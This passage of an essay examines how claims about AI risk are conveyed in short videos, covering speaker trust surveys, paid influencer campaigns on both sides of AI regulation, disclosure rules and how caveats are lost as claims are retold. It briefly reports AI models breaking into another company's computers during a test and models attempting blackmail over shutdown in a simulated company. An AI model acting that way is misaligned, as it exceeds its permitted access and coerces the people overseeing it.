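High view counts are weak evidence that viewers understood the claim. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view whenever a Short starts to play, even if the viewer swipes away immediately. Trazzi's YouTube totals from that summer therefore include an unknown number of people who heard only a word or two. Keltan, one of the organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us, told Transformer he hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. That is a reasonable way to judge an advertising budget, but by that measure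 a clip that left a million people with a false belief would be a great success.

CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, doubts that reach will bring in new supporters. CJ suspects that the programme can only reach people who already agree with its founders unless it makes a moral argument that ordinary people share, such as one based on resentment of billionaires or concern for the family. No test of the videos on strangers supports this, and presumably not all of Warren's followers already had views about superintelligence. But viewers can hear about a breach without accepting the argument about extinction, and the view count doesn't measure how many accept it.

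Fernandez raises an objection to his own project that I find more serious. Busy people judge a cause by the average quality of the arguments they happen to hear, not by the best one available, so many weak clips could make a good argument look bad. He says this makes perfect sense but thinks it is too clever a reason to keep people uninformed. A less drastic response is to post fewer and better clips, though that is difficult under a rule of posting a video every day.

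### Choices for the maker

A clip has room for one claim, as the 15-second scripts about shutdown and blackmail showed. Its first sentence should also be accurate without the rest, since some viewers will hear nothing else. "An AI escaped and attacked a company" would be a poor start to a video about the Hugging Face breach. This version has 38 words:

> AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, apparently for reasons to do with the test. The company noticed the break-in and contained it without help.

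A viewer who leaves after the first sentence knows that the break-in was real and happened during a test, but not that the company contained it. A cautious writer might mention the containment earlier.

Fernandez distinguishes features that get people to watch an argument from features that make it seem stronger. He is fairly relaxed about attractive presenters if they only get people to watch. The same distinction applies to openings. A silver-painted face or a joke can stop someone from swiping without changing what they learn about AI, but putting "murder" in the title changes what they think happened.

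The speaker should say the condition aloud, preferably in the same sentence as the result. A written caption is easy to miss, and it may disappear when someone reposts the video. The condition is harder to edit out of "In a simulated company, every model tried blackmail" than out of "Every model tried blackmail. This was a simulation." The subtitles should include the condition too, because some people watch with the sound off.

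A series can cover more than one claim, but few people will see all of it. If one in ten viewers of each part saw the next, one in a hundred viewers of the first part would see all of a three-part series. People who have already decided to learn about a subject may also prefer one longer video. In *Preclass video nanolearning or microlearning in blended medical education*, teachers offered 140 medical students six clips, each under two minutes, or the same clips joined together. Of these students, 79 chose the joined version, 18 chose the separate clips, and the rest had no preference.

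A longer version is therefore worth making for the few who want it. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* recommends that beginners start with TikTok and then move to YouTube for depth, and YouTube lets creators link a Short to one of their longer videos. Going by Trazzi's profile clicks, a few thousand people in a million might follow up, which is enough to justify the longer video. The short one still needs to include the conditions, because most viewers will probably see only that.

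A bare probability of extinction is better left out of a 15-second clip, because naming the forecaster, the outcome and the time span would take up most of it. The full four-premise argument is also better left out, because it doesn't fit and would probably sound like a prediction if rushed.

A forecast with a relative date gradually becomes misleading as the video ages. Trazzi listed one of his clips as "AIs will be writing essentially all of the code in 12 months". A feed can show a video long after it is posted, and a viewer who sees this one the following spring will count the 12 months from then. Naming the month and year would fix this.

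Clips about developing news are harder to fix. A creator who covered the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI traced it to its own test couldn't have told viewers the cause, and any later video would have reached different people. If the missing fact could reverse the clip's point, it is better to wait a few days and lose the views.

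## Choosing who speaks and saying who pays

Viewers of a short video can check some of its claims by thinking them through, such as the argument that a shutdown would stop a system from reaching its goal. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on who makes it. But hardly anyone will check that 16 models threatened an executive, and nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, so viewers have to rely on the speaker for those claims. The choice of speaker therefore matters most for a forecast, less for an experiment with published methods, and least for an argument.

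### Trust, and deserving it

Trusting a speaker means judging that they know the subject, tell the truth about it and mean well by their audience. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) call these expertise, integrity and benevolence, and measure them by asking people to rate an expert on scales between opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest". A speaker can do well on one and badly on another. Someone might think that the head of an AI company understands the technology but would say anything to sell it. The same person might believe that a favourite beauty creator means well, but doubt that she has read the paper she is talking about.

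Audiences can misjudge which speakers deserve trust. A speaker deserves it if they know the research, report it accurately and would admit a mistake. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is a poor aim in itself, since people should trust only those who are trustworthy. A survey can measure how much people trust a speaker, but somebody has to compare what the speaker says with the full claim to find out whether that trust is deserved. A popular presenter who gets the claim wrong is worse than a well-informed researcher whom viewers dislike and may ignore, because viewers will believe the presenter's mistake.

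### How Americans rate AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed a national panel using 13 statements, grouped into five factors: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their science corrects itself and brings benefits. They asked 1,555 adults about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024, and 1,716 in February 2025. They asked 1,538 adults about climate scientists in November 2023. The table shows seven of the statements, and higher scores are more favourable.

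| Average rating, 1–5 | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Catch their mistakes | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
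| Benefit me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists had the lowest ratings overall, and their ratings did not change statistically significantly between 2024 and 2025. In 2025 they were 0.26 points behind scientists in general on competence and 0.59 behind on trustworthiness. So respondents mostly accepted that AI scientists know what they are doing, but had more doubts about their honesty and values. AI scientists' lowest rating in both years was for unintended consequences.

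Politics made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. In 2025 liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology explained 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists and 31% for climate scientists. An audience's politics are therefore a poor guide to how it will receive an AI researcher, though this evidence predates the 2026 campaigns.

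"AI scientist" is vague, though. One respondent might have thought of Geoffrey Hinton and another of an engineer at OpenAI, and the ratings don't show which of them a viewer would believe. The low score for unintended consequences could even help somebody who warns about AI, because people who think AI scientists are careless may well believe one who admits it.

Other surveys cover scientists, companies and creators, but their questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024), 76% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern as Walter and colleagues on a much larger scale, with 78% of respondents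 thinking scientists qualified but only 57% thinking most of them honest.

People trust AI companies less. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59% of the public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The 2025 edition of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found that 47% of people across its markets saw online influencers as a major source of false or misleading information, the same share as for national politicians. This figure reflects opinions of influencers in general, and people often think better of the ones they follow.

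### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Critics often say that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. The charge has roughly four steps:

1. Warnings make AI look powerful, which attracts customers and investors.
2. They also encourage rules that suit large companies, either because small rivals can't afford to comply or because the rules leave present products alone.
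3. Companies issue the warnings for these reasons.
4. The warnings are therefore no evidence of real danger.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a version of the first two. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article. She thinks they draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Huxiu gives Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. The company announced that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and on the same page priced access for 12 selected organisations at $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also offered up to $100 million in free usage, which may suggest that it wanted more than revenue, though free credit is also a common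 way to win customers.

The part about regulation has some support too. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, an advocacy group that presents itself as fighting "Big Tech". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. The blogger fromjason extends the charge to Hank Green, whose videos he thinks repeat an argument that would end open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires. He shows that Green's claims resemble what company heads have told Congress, but that doesn't establish that Green is helping them.

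Whether warnings attract investors is less clear. One commenter on a Substack post about AI risk thinks the companies need hype because they are about to sell shares to the public. A commentator at The Daily Wire asks why a company would go on national television just before that same sale and say its product might eliminate humanity. Both arguments sound reasonable, so the timing of a share sale doesn't seem to reveal much about motive. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction had driven investment.

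The best-known reply is that people make sacrifices to give these warnings. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mainly through cultural pressure, and that worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. A company that wanted to frighten the public would let its staff speak without having to resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first stock options were due, according to an Axios report relayed by Huxiu.

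This is good evidence about Coxon but weaker evidence about Anthropic, which did not make the same sacrifice. A company could benefit from a measured warning by its chief executive and still dislike an employee telling millions of people that colleagues expect to kill everyone. The discouragement also can't be very strict, since Hubinger gave his estimate in public while working at Anthropic, and more than 1,100 people at the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". So thezvi's point refutes the claim that companies want as much fear as possible, but they could still want a certain amount of it on their own terms.

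The charge is weakest when it treats a company's motive for giving a warning as evidence that the warning is false. A firm that sells burglar alarms has an obvious reason to talk about burglary, but that doesn't change the burglary rate. The companies' motives also can't explain warnings from people who don't work for them. Irving John Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when no such company existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the companies' product. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't trying to help the companies, though he sees a "real risk" that many are too cosy with them.

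The charge is still a good reason to give a company's word little weight on its own. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger prosecutors than when he argued for weaker ones. People give extra credit to someone who speaks against their own interest. A chief executive who warns about his own product may get that credit, and if Bender is right, he hasn't earned it. The conservatives in the Engagious groups apparently didn't give executives that credit. A writer can avoid the problem by using a speaker with no stake in the company, or by relying on evidence that outsiders can inspect.

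David Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation. According to Fortune (2025), he says wealthy donors have manufactured the public's distrust of AI through a supposed $1 billion effort he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of funders. The funding exists, but that doesn't show it caused the distrust. Americans already gave AI scientists poor ratings in February 2024, before the sponsored videos described below.

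### Money for warnings

Some sponsorship is open. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the institute had funded 30 projects since launching a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The program's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Green's SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and both sides acknowledge the payment.

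Green said he wants viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards thinking extinction "silly", so ControlAI evidently didn't require him to share its view. He didn't say in his statement who wrote the script.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube following, said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn about extinction from AI. Huxiu gives the video's title in Chinese, roughly "Someone Pays Me to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". The firm would not name its client, and she refused the offer. By her account, the script was already complete, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show, and she could change very little.

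Hossenfelder's video is the only first-hand source for this offer. Nobody has publicly identified the client, and there are no payments to trace because she turned the money down. She also said that people pay for optimistic AI videos in the same way and that most such deals stay secret. She is a credible witness to the offer she received, but one creator can't know how most deals work.

The Future of Life Institute has also bought advertising on a larger scale. On 9 February 2026 it announced "Protect What's Human", a campaign for stricter regulation with an initial budget of up to $8 million. Huxiu reports that the first round concentrated on Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with $1.2 million for television, streaming and social media in North Carolina alone. The two main advertisements, *Wisdom* and *Hands*, show farmers, carpenters and children on bicycles, and almost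 no technology. They make no technical claims, which avoids the risk of technical errors.

The campaign's announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. She is an excellent witness to what happened in her family, and nobody should need technical credentials to be heard on that subject. But her experience gives her no special knowledge of whether people could lose control of a superintelligence, and a script that used her story to support that claim would rely on trust she earned by speaking about something else.

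A public relations firm called People First recruits creators for the campaign. On its page, the firm seeks builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and requires no minimum number of followers. Creators submit a draft within a common framework, revise it, post it and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. Huxiu sees this as a way to manufacture the appearance of public opinion. A teacher who already worries about AI may be sincere in such a video, but viewers would judge it differently if they knew about the framework and the fee. Huxiu doesn't report how many of the posts mention them.

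Huxiu also describes a June 2026 job advertisement in which the Center for AI Safety offered $120,000 to $160,000 for a social media manager. The manager would turn research into posts, take part in comment threads and "build the amplifier network" of creators and clip editors. Huxiu concludes from this that an organisation is behind much of the fear that seems to appear suddenly in people's feeds. The advertisement shows that the center wanted such a network, but not how large it became or whether its members are paid.

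Publicity can also be organised without payment. Coxon told CNN that he had worked on the wording of his resignation post with friends and asked people to help with the first round of sharing. Elon Musk called the affair a "psyop". As Huxiu notes, getting help from friends with a draft is not a conspiracy, and neither Musk nor anyone else produced evidence for his claim.

### Money against warnings

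Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Transformer examined federal records and found that it had received at least $50 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the company Perplexity, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Huxiu gives a later total of more than $140 million, a figure that comes from the committee itself and includes pledges. That is far more than the $8 million campaign, but most of the difference may go to elections rather than to creators or advertising about AI.

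The committee's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Google and Meta's figures, it spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up. If nearly all the supporters came that way, each cost about a dollar. The organisations did not address Transformer's questions. Half a million sign-ups are weak evidence of a spontaneous movement, though people who click on an advertisement may agree with it.

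WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI was also paying creators. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of that report, describes two stages. Lifestyle creators first posted praise for American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In a suggested script, the speaker said she had just learned that China might get her children's data and take American jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the scripts worked the message into everyday activities such as cooking, and that some creators declined because the focus on China made them uncomfortable.

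WIRED's information came from an employee of the marketing agency SM4 and from creators who had received offers. A 1 April post by Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, also supports the story. In it, she favoured investment in American technology. WIRED found that the post carried an advertising label but no sponsor's name. When The Insider looked later, somebody had added that Strahle was proud to work with Build American AI.

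OpenAI said that it has no corporate connection with either organisation and has given them no money or other support. A Palantir representative also denied that the company had funded them. OpenAI's denial is compatible with the donations that Brockman, its president, made to the committee behind the campaign, because he gave his own money. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, ignored this distinction when it called the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded" in a press release. It is unclear how many creators took the $5,000.

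On 16 November 2026 Model Republic published a larger investigation by Philip Dowdell, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* He concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to post links to articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about China and chips. Three of the articles took a cautious or pro-safety line.

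Most of the evidence comes from the links. Each link usually passed through mycreator.studio, which recorded the creator and the campaign, before opening the article. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend", the name of an influencer marketing company. An archived version of that company's software included terms under which creators earn a fee for each click, sign-up or other result. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links also invited her followers to become paid influencers, with a referral link to Urban Legend.

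Together these make payment quite probable, but a tracking code doesn't prove that a particular person received money for a particular post. The clients are even harder to identify. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, and other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) presents the payments as fact in its headline, although Dowdell called them only likely.

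No conclusive evidence connects Nvidia to the payments, although it would profit from the chip sales. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* makes this clear in the text, but its summary wrongly assigns all 80 influencers to the chip campaign. That figure covers every AI campaign Dowdell found. TechRadar also gives the influencers a combined following of about 14 million. If that is a simple total, it counts people who follow several of them more than once.

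An earlier case came in January, the day after President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Influencers began attacking a bill that would have had Congress review such exports, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Microsoft had endorsed the bill, so the industry was not united.

Model Republic also takes a side. It belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. In *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Leighton Woodhouse tells readers that The Midas Project employs him to make YouTube videos about AI risk. Dowdell published his data, so others can check the links without trusting him.

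How these campaigns pay creators may affect accuracy. A creator paid a flat $5,000 earns the same from a dull video as from an alarming one, but a fee for every click gives creators a reason to exaggerate each time they post, even if a safety organisation is paying.

### What disclosure does to an audience

Most research on disclosure concerns product advertising. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page with an advertisement written like an article, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when the wording was vaguer. A label therefore does little if viewers don't notice or understand it, which is a particular risk in a video they may leave after three seconds.

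When people do notice a disclosure, they become more sceptical. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) found that, on average, disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. So a sponsor who wants to persuade people has a reason to keep the label small.

Political messages are closer to the AI campaigns. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group. Those who also learned about the group's donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate, although the effect depended on how the researchers presented the information. This suggests that a name like "Build American AI" isn't enough, since few viewers will know who is behind it. Nor is "Future of Life Institute",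 which a viewer could easily mistake for a medical charity.

Disclosure can also make the speaker behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a closer look at the jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed, perhaps because they felt the estimators had been warned. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. A creator might feel free to read out a sponsor's exaggeration after saying "this video is sponsored".

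These experiments measured attitudes and estimates, and nothing in them suggests that disclosure makes a technical claim harder to understand. Someone who only wants to explain the claim therefore loses little by naming the sponsor. Viewers may trust the speaker a little less, which may be justified.

### What the rules require

American disclosure rules are stricter for product endorsements than for advocacy. Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, creators should clearly disclose any payment that could affect how people judge an endorsement, in the video itself, where viewers will notice. The guides concern advertising for products and services, so they plainly apply to someone paid to recommend a chatbot. But a video that warns about extinction, or about China winning the AI race, may not sell anything, and the commission has little authority over genuine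 nonprofits.

Election law doesn't always reveal who paid for a message about AI. Super PACs have to report their donors and spending, but a nonprofit like Build American AI can usually keep its donors secret, and federal election rules don't specifically require influencers to say in a post that they were paid. Those rules may not even apply to a video about an AI bill if it doesn't name a candidate. American broadcasters, by contrast, have to identify whoever paid for a message, so the same 30-second video about AI could carry a sponsor's name on a local TV station in Iowa but not on Instagram.

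The European Union goes further. Since October 2025 its regulation on political advertising has required labels that name the sponsor, along with information about the funding. The regulation covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so it could apply to a sponsored video for or against AI rules. Platforms also have their own rules. YouTube makes creators declare paid promotion, but its standard label doesn't name the payer. TikTok prohibits paid political content, including payments to creators, although whether "I'm on Team USA in the AI race" counts as political is debatable.

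### Four questions about a sponsored video

Since the law leaves so much out, viewers and editors have to ask for themselves who paid, who wrote the script, what the speaker could change and what the audience learned about the deal. The public record answers these questions unevenly for the cases above:

| Case | Who paid? | Who wrote the script? | What could the speaker change? | What was disclosed? |
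|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciShow episode | ControlAI | Not reported | Not reported, but Green doubts the extinction claim | Both sides acknowledge the payment |
| Offer to Hossenfelder | An unnamed client of a lobbying firm | The firm, she says | Very little, she says | Nothing, since she refused |
| Build American AI videos | Build American AI, through agencies | Agencies suggested the text | Unclear | In Strahle's case, first an advertising label and later the sponsor's name |
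| Links on X | Unknown in most cases | Unknown | Unknown | Usually nothing |

Naming whoever paid the creator is often not enough. If a nonprofit paid, viewers also need to know who funds it and what it wants. If a marketing agency paid, they need to know who its client is. A video about an AI company's research also needs to mention the company's role in producing the evidence, even if no money went to the creator.

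The question about changes is probably the most revealing, because a sponsored explanation can easily be accurate. A sponsor might pay for a month of a creator's time, check the facts and leave the conclusion alone. But if the creator couldn't add "in a simulated company" to a sentence about blackmail, the sponsor is the real speaker, and viewers can't use the creator's reputation for honesty to judge the claim. An editor can test this by asking to compare the first draft with the published version. A creator can test it before signing by asking to include one expert who disagrees.

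A full disclosure takes about ten seconds to read aloud:

> A group that campaigns for stricter AI laws paid for this video. We wrote the script, and the group could correct factual errors but not change our conclusions.

The actual disclosure should name the group that paid and come near the start. A 15-second clip has room only for about four seconds of disclosure, such as "Paid for by [group name], which wants stricter AI laws." If the sponsor objects to including it, the creator has reason to be wary.

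## Following the claim as others repeat it

Even a creator who names the sponsor and keeps every condition attached to the claim controls only their own version. Other people will clip the video, write headlines about it, summarise it in posts and argue about it in the comments. A retelling chain is the sequence of versions from paper to press release, headline, post, clip and comment. The claim can change at any link, even if nobody means to mislead.

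A claim can lose its conditions after a few retellings even if most people repeat them. Suppose each person who repeats the blackmail result has an 80% chance of keeping the words "in a simulated company". After five retellings, the words have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of surviving. If the claim has three conditions and people keep or drop each one independently with the same odds, only about 3.5% of versions still have all three. For half the versions to keep a single condition through five retellings, each person would need about an 87% chance of keeping it.

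The calculation assumes that nobody restores a lost condition. Someone who returns to the paper can do so, and their version is then one step from the original instead of five. The 80% is also only an illustration. Researchers have measured the actual rates at several links, mostly for health research, and some are much worse.

### From the paper to the headline

Much of the exaggeration of science that journalists are often blamed for is already in the press releases they receive. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether the releases and stories gave more direct advice than the papers, made stronger causal claims from correlational results, or drew stronger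 conclusions about people from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Scientists share responsibility for this because they approve university press releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. AI organisations can do the same to their own claims, as the Center for AI Safety did in the headline of its 2023 press release.

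Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. For each of the three kinds of exaggeration, releases with it got into the news about seven percentage points more often than those without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 20 points, so a press officer who believes exaggeration helps could still be right.

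The study also can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a press officer and a reporter might each exaggerate an exciting finding independently. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that addressed this problem. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording for the headline and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, and for the third, they suggested both changes. For the control group, they suggested only a harmless synonym. They then checked 2,257 news stories.

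In the randomised comparison, headlines improved slightly, with 56% matching the evidence when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% when they hadn't. The differences in the stories' main claims and explicit statements were not significant. One reason is that the groups of press releases ended up quite similar, because press offices accepted only 66 of the 111 statements the researchers suggested and most releases in the control group were already worded appropriately.

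The differences are much larger when stories are grouped by the wording the releases actually used. Main claims matched the evidence in 67% of stories when the release's wording did, and in 39% when it didn't. For headlines, the figures were 60% and 32%. These groups weren't randomised, so some of the difference could arise because careful press offices deal with careful journalists. Neither comparison found that releases with appropriate wording got less coverage.

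Even when the release included an explicit statement about cause and effect, only 20% of the resulting stories included one. If a condition about AI had a 20% chance of being kept in the first retelling and an 80% chance in each of the next four, about 8% of the final versions would still have it. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on releases about AI, but a sentence such as "this was a simulation", placed in the fifth paragraph, is the same sort of statement.

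### Summaries of summaries

A short version can be wrong because it is short or because its writer worked from a version that was already wrong. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West separated these two causes in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019). They took 16 abstracts from a leading medical journal, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid people online to shorten them. Some people worked in chains, where the first person cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, the next cut that version to 500, and so on through 250 and 125 to 64. Others shortened the original abstract directly to each length.

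The studies' conclusions lost the most accuracy. Versions from the chains gave the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than versions of the same length written from the abstract. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers took smoking and other factors into account. The final version in one chain contradicted this.

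A key word that had survived several retellings became more likely to survive the next one, while a fact became less likely to. Repeated retellings of the blackmail experiment could therefore keep the words "AI", "blackmail" and "shutdown" but lose the facts about what happened.

A good summary early in the chain partly made up for this. People who worked from the best available summary preserved most kinds of fact about as well as people who had read the abstract, or better, but they preserved the conclusion less well. Knowing the subject helped people who worked from the abstract keep more facts, but made no significant difference for those who worked from a summary. Experts who read only a headline may therefore have little advantage over other readers.

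The participants were lay people shortening medical abstracts in good faith. Outside the study, a retold claim could end up more accurate, because a journalist can call the researcher, or less accurate, because a campaigner may distort it on purpose.

Chatbots now do some of this summarising. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the study supported, such as a result about one group of patients presented as a result about patients in general. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and the worst three (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

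Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for overgeneralising. They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, about 35% of the models' summaries would. If 30% of the human ones did, about 68% of the models' would. Both differences are large, but the models are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

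With a claim about AI risk, the typical error would be to turn "16 models in a simulated company" into "AI models". Someone who uses a chatbot to write a post can check whether the summary names the system and the setting, and add them if they are missing.

### Less detail, more alarm

People also pass on a feeling about a risk, which can outlast the details. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass on information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. The content gradually disappeared, while the perceived risk spread and grew.

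Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tried something similar with nuclear energy and food additives. They arranged 154 people into 14 chains, seven for each topic. The first person in each chain read four articles that were balanced overall and wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, but those about food additives did not.

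The researchers chose nuclear energy because people dread it, meaning they see the danger as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. Extinction from AI fits that description at least as well. But the difference between the two topics is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direct test found no significant difference in how fast negativity grew, and people's own sense of the risk rose by about the same amount for both.

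At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message. These people distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. But their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than the first person's, and not detectably less negative than those in the other branch. With only seven chains per topic, the study could easily have missed a modest calming effect.

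The University of Warwick's press release about this experiment quotes Hills as saying that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction". This claim goes further than the paper. The researchers reintroduced the articles at only one position, so they couldn't have found that resistance to correction grows with sharing. The people who reread the articles also made far fewer errors.

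An anxious public doesn't necessarily amplify a warning more than a calm one does. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, gave 146 people articles about triclosan and asked them to inform someone else. Concern rose less among those the researchers had put under stress beforehand.

### Amplification and damping

The wider process is usually called the social amplification of risk. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) introduced the idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes cause a huge public reaction. They describe scientists, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and friends as "stations" that receive signals about a risk, strengthen some, weaken others and pass them on. The reaction can then have further effects. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident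 of 1979 probably killed nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and enormous costs for the industry.

Despite its name, the theory also covers damping, in which the public takes little interest in a serious hazard. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples from the 1980s. This flexibility is also a weakness, since the theory can accommodate either panic or indifference after the event. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict a reaction.

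They also deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. Researchers can at least compare public concern about radon with an estimate of deaths. Experts disagree too widely about catastrophe from AI for anyone to tell whether the public reaction is too strong or too weak overall. Checking whether a particular retelling has changed the original claim is much easier, and a sceptic and a believer can agree on the answer.

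Some experiments show damping directly. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, connected players could send each other danger or safety signals before a possible "disaster". They were more likely to send safety signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round of this kind of game, but true warnings overtook them in later rounds. By then, the players had seen how a round turned out, and people can't get that kind of feedback about extinction.

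A bigger story can also draw coverage away from a risk. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce (2025) studied 20 years of American risk news and found that other risks got less coverage during the "War on Terror" and COVID-19. An accurate report about AI might get little attention because it came out while a bigger story dominated the news.

### The Hugging Face break-in

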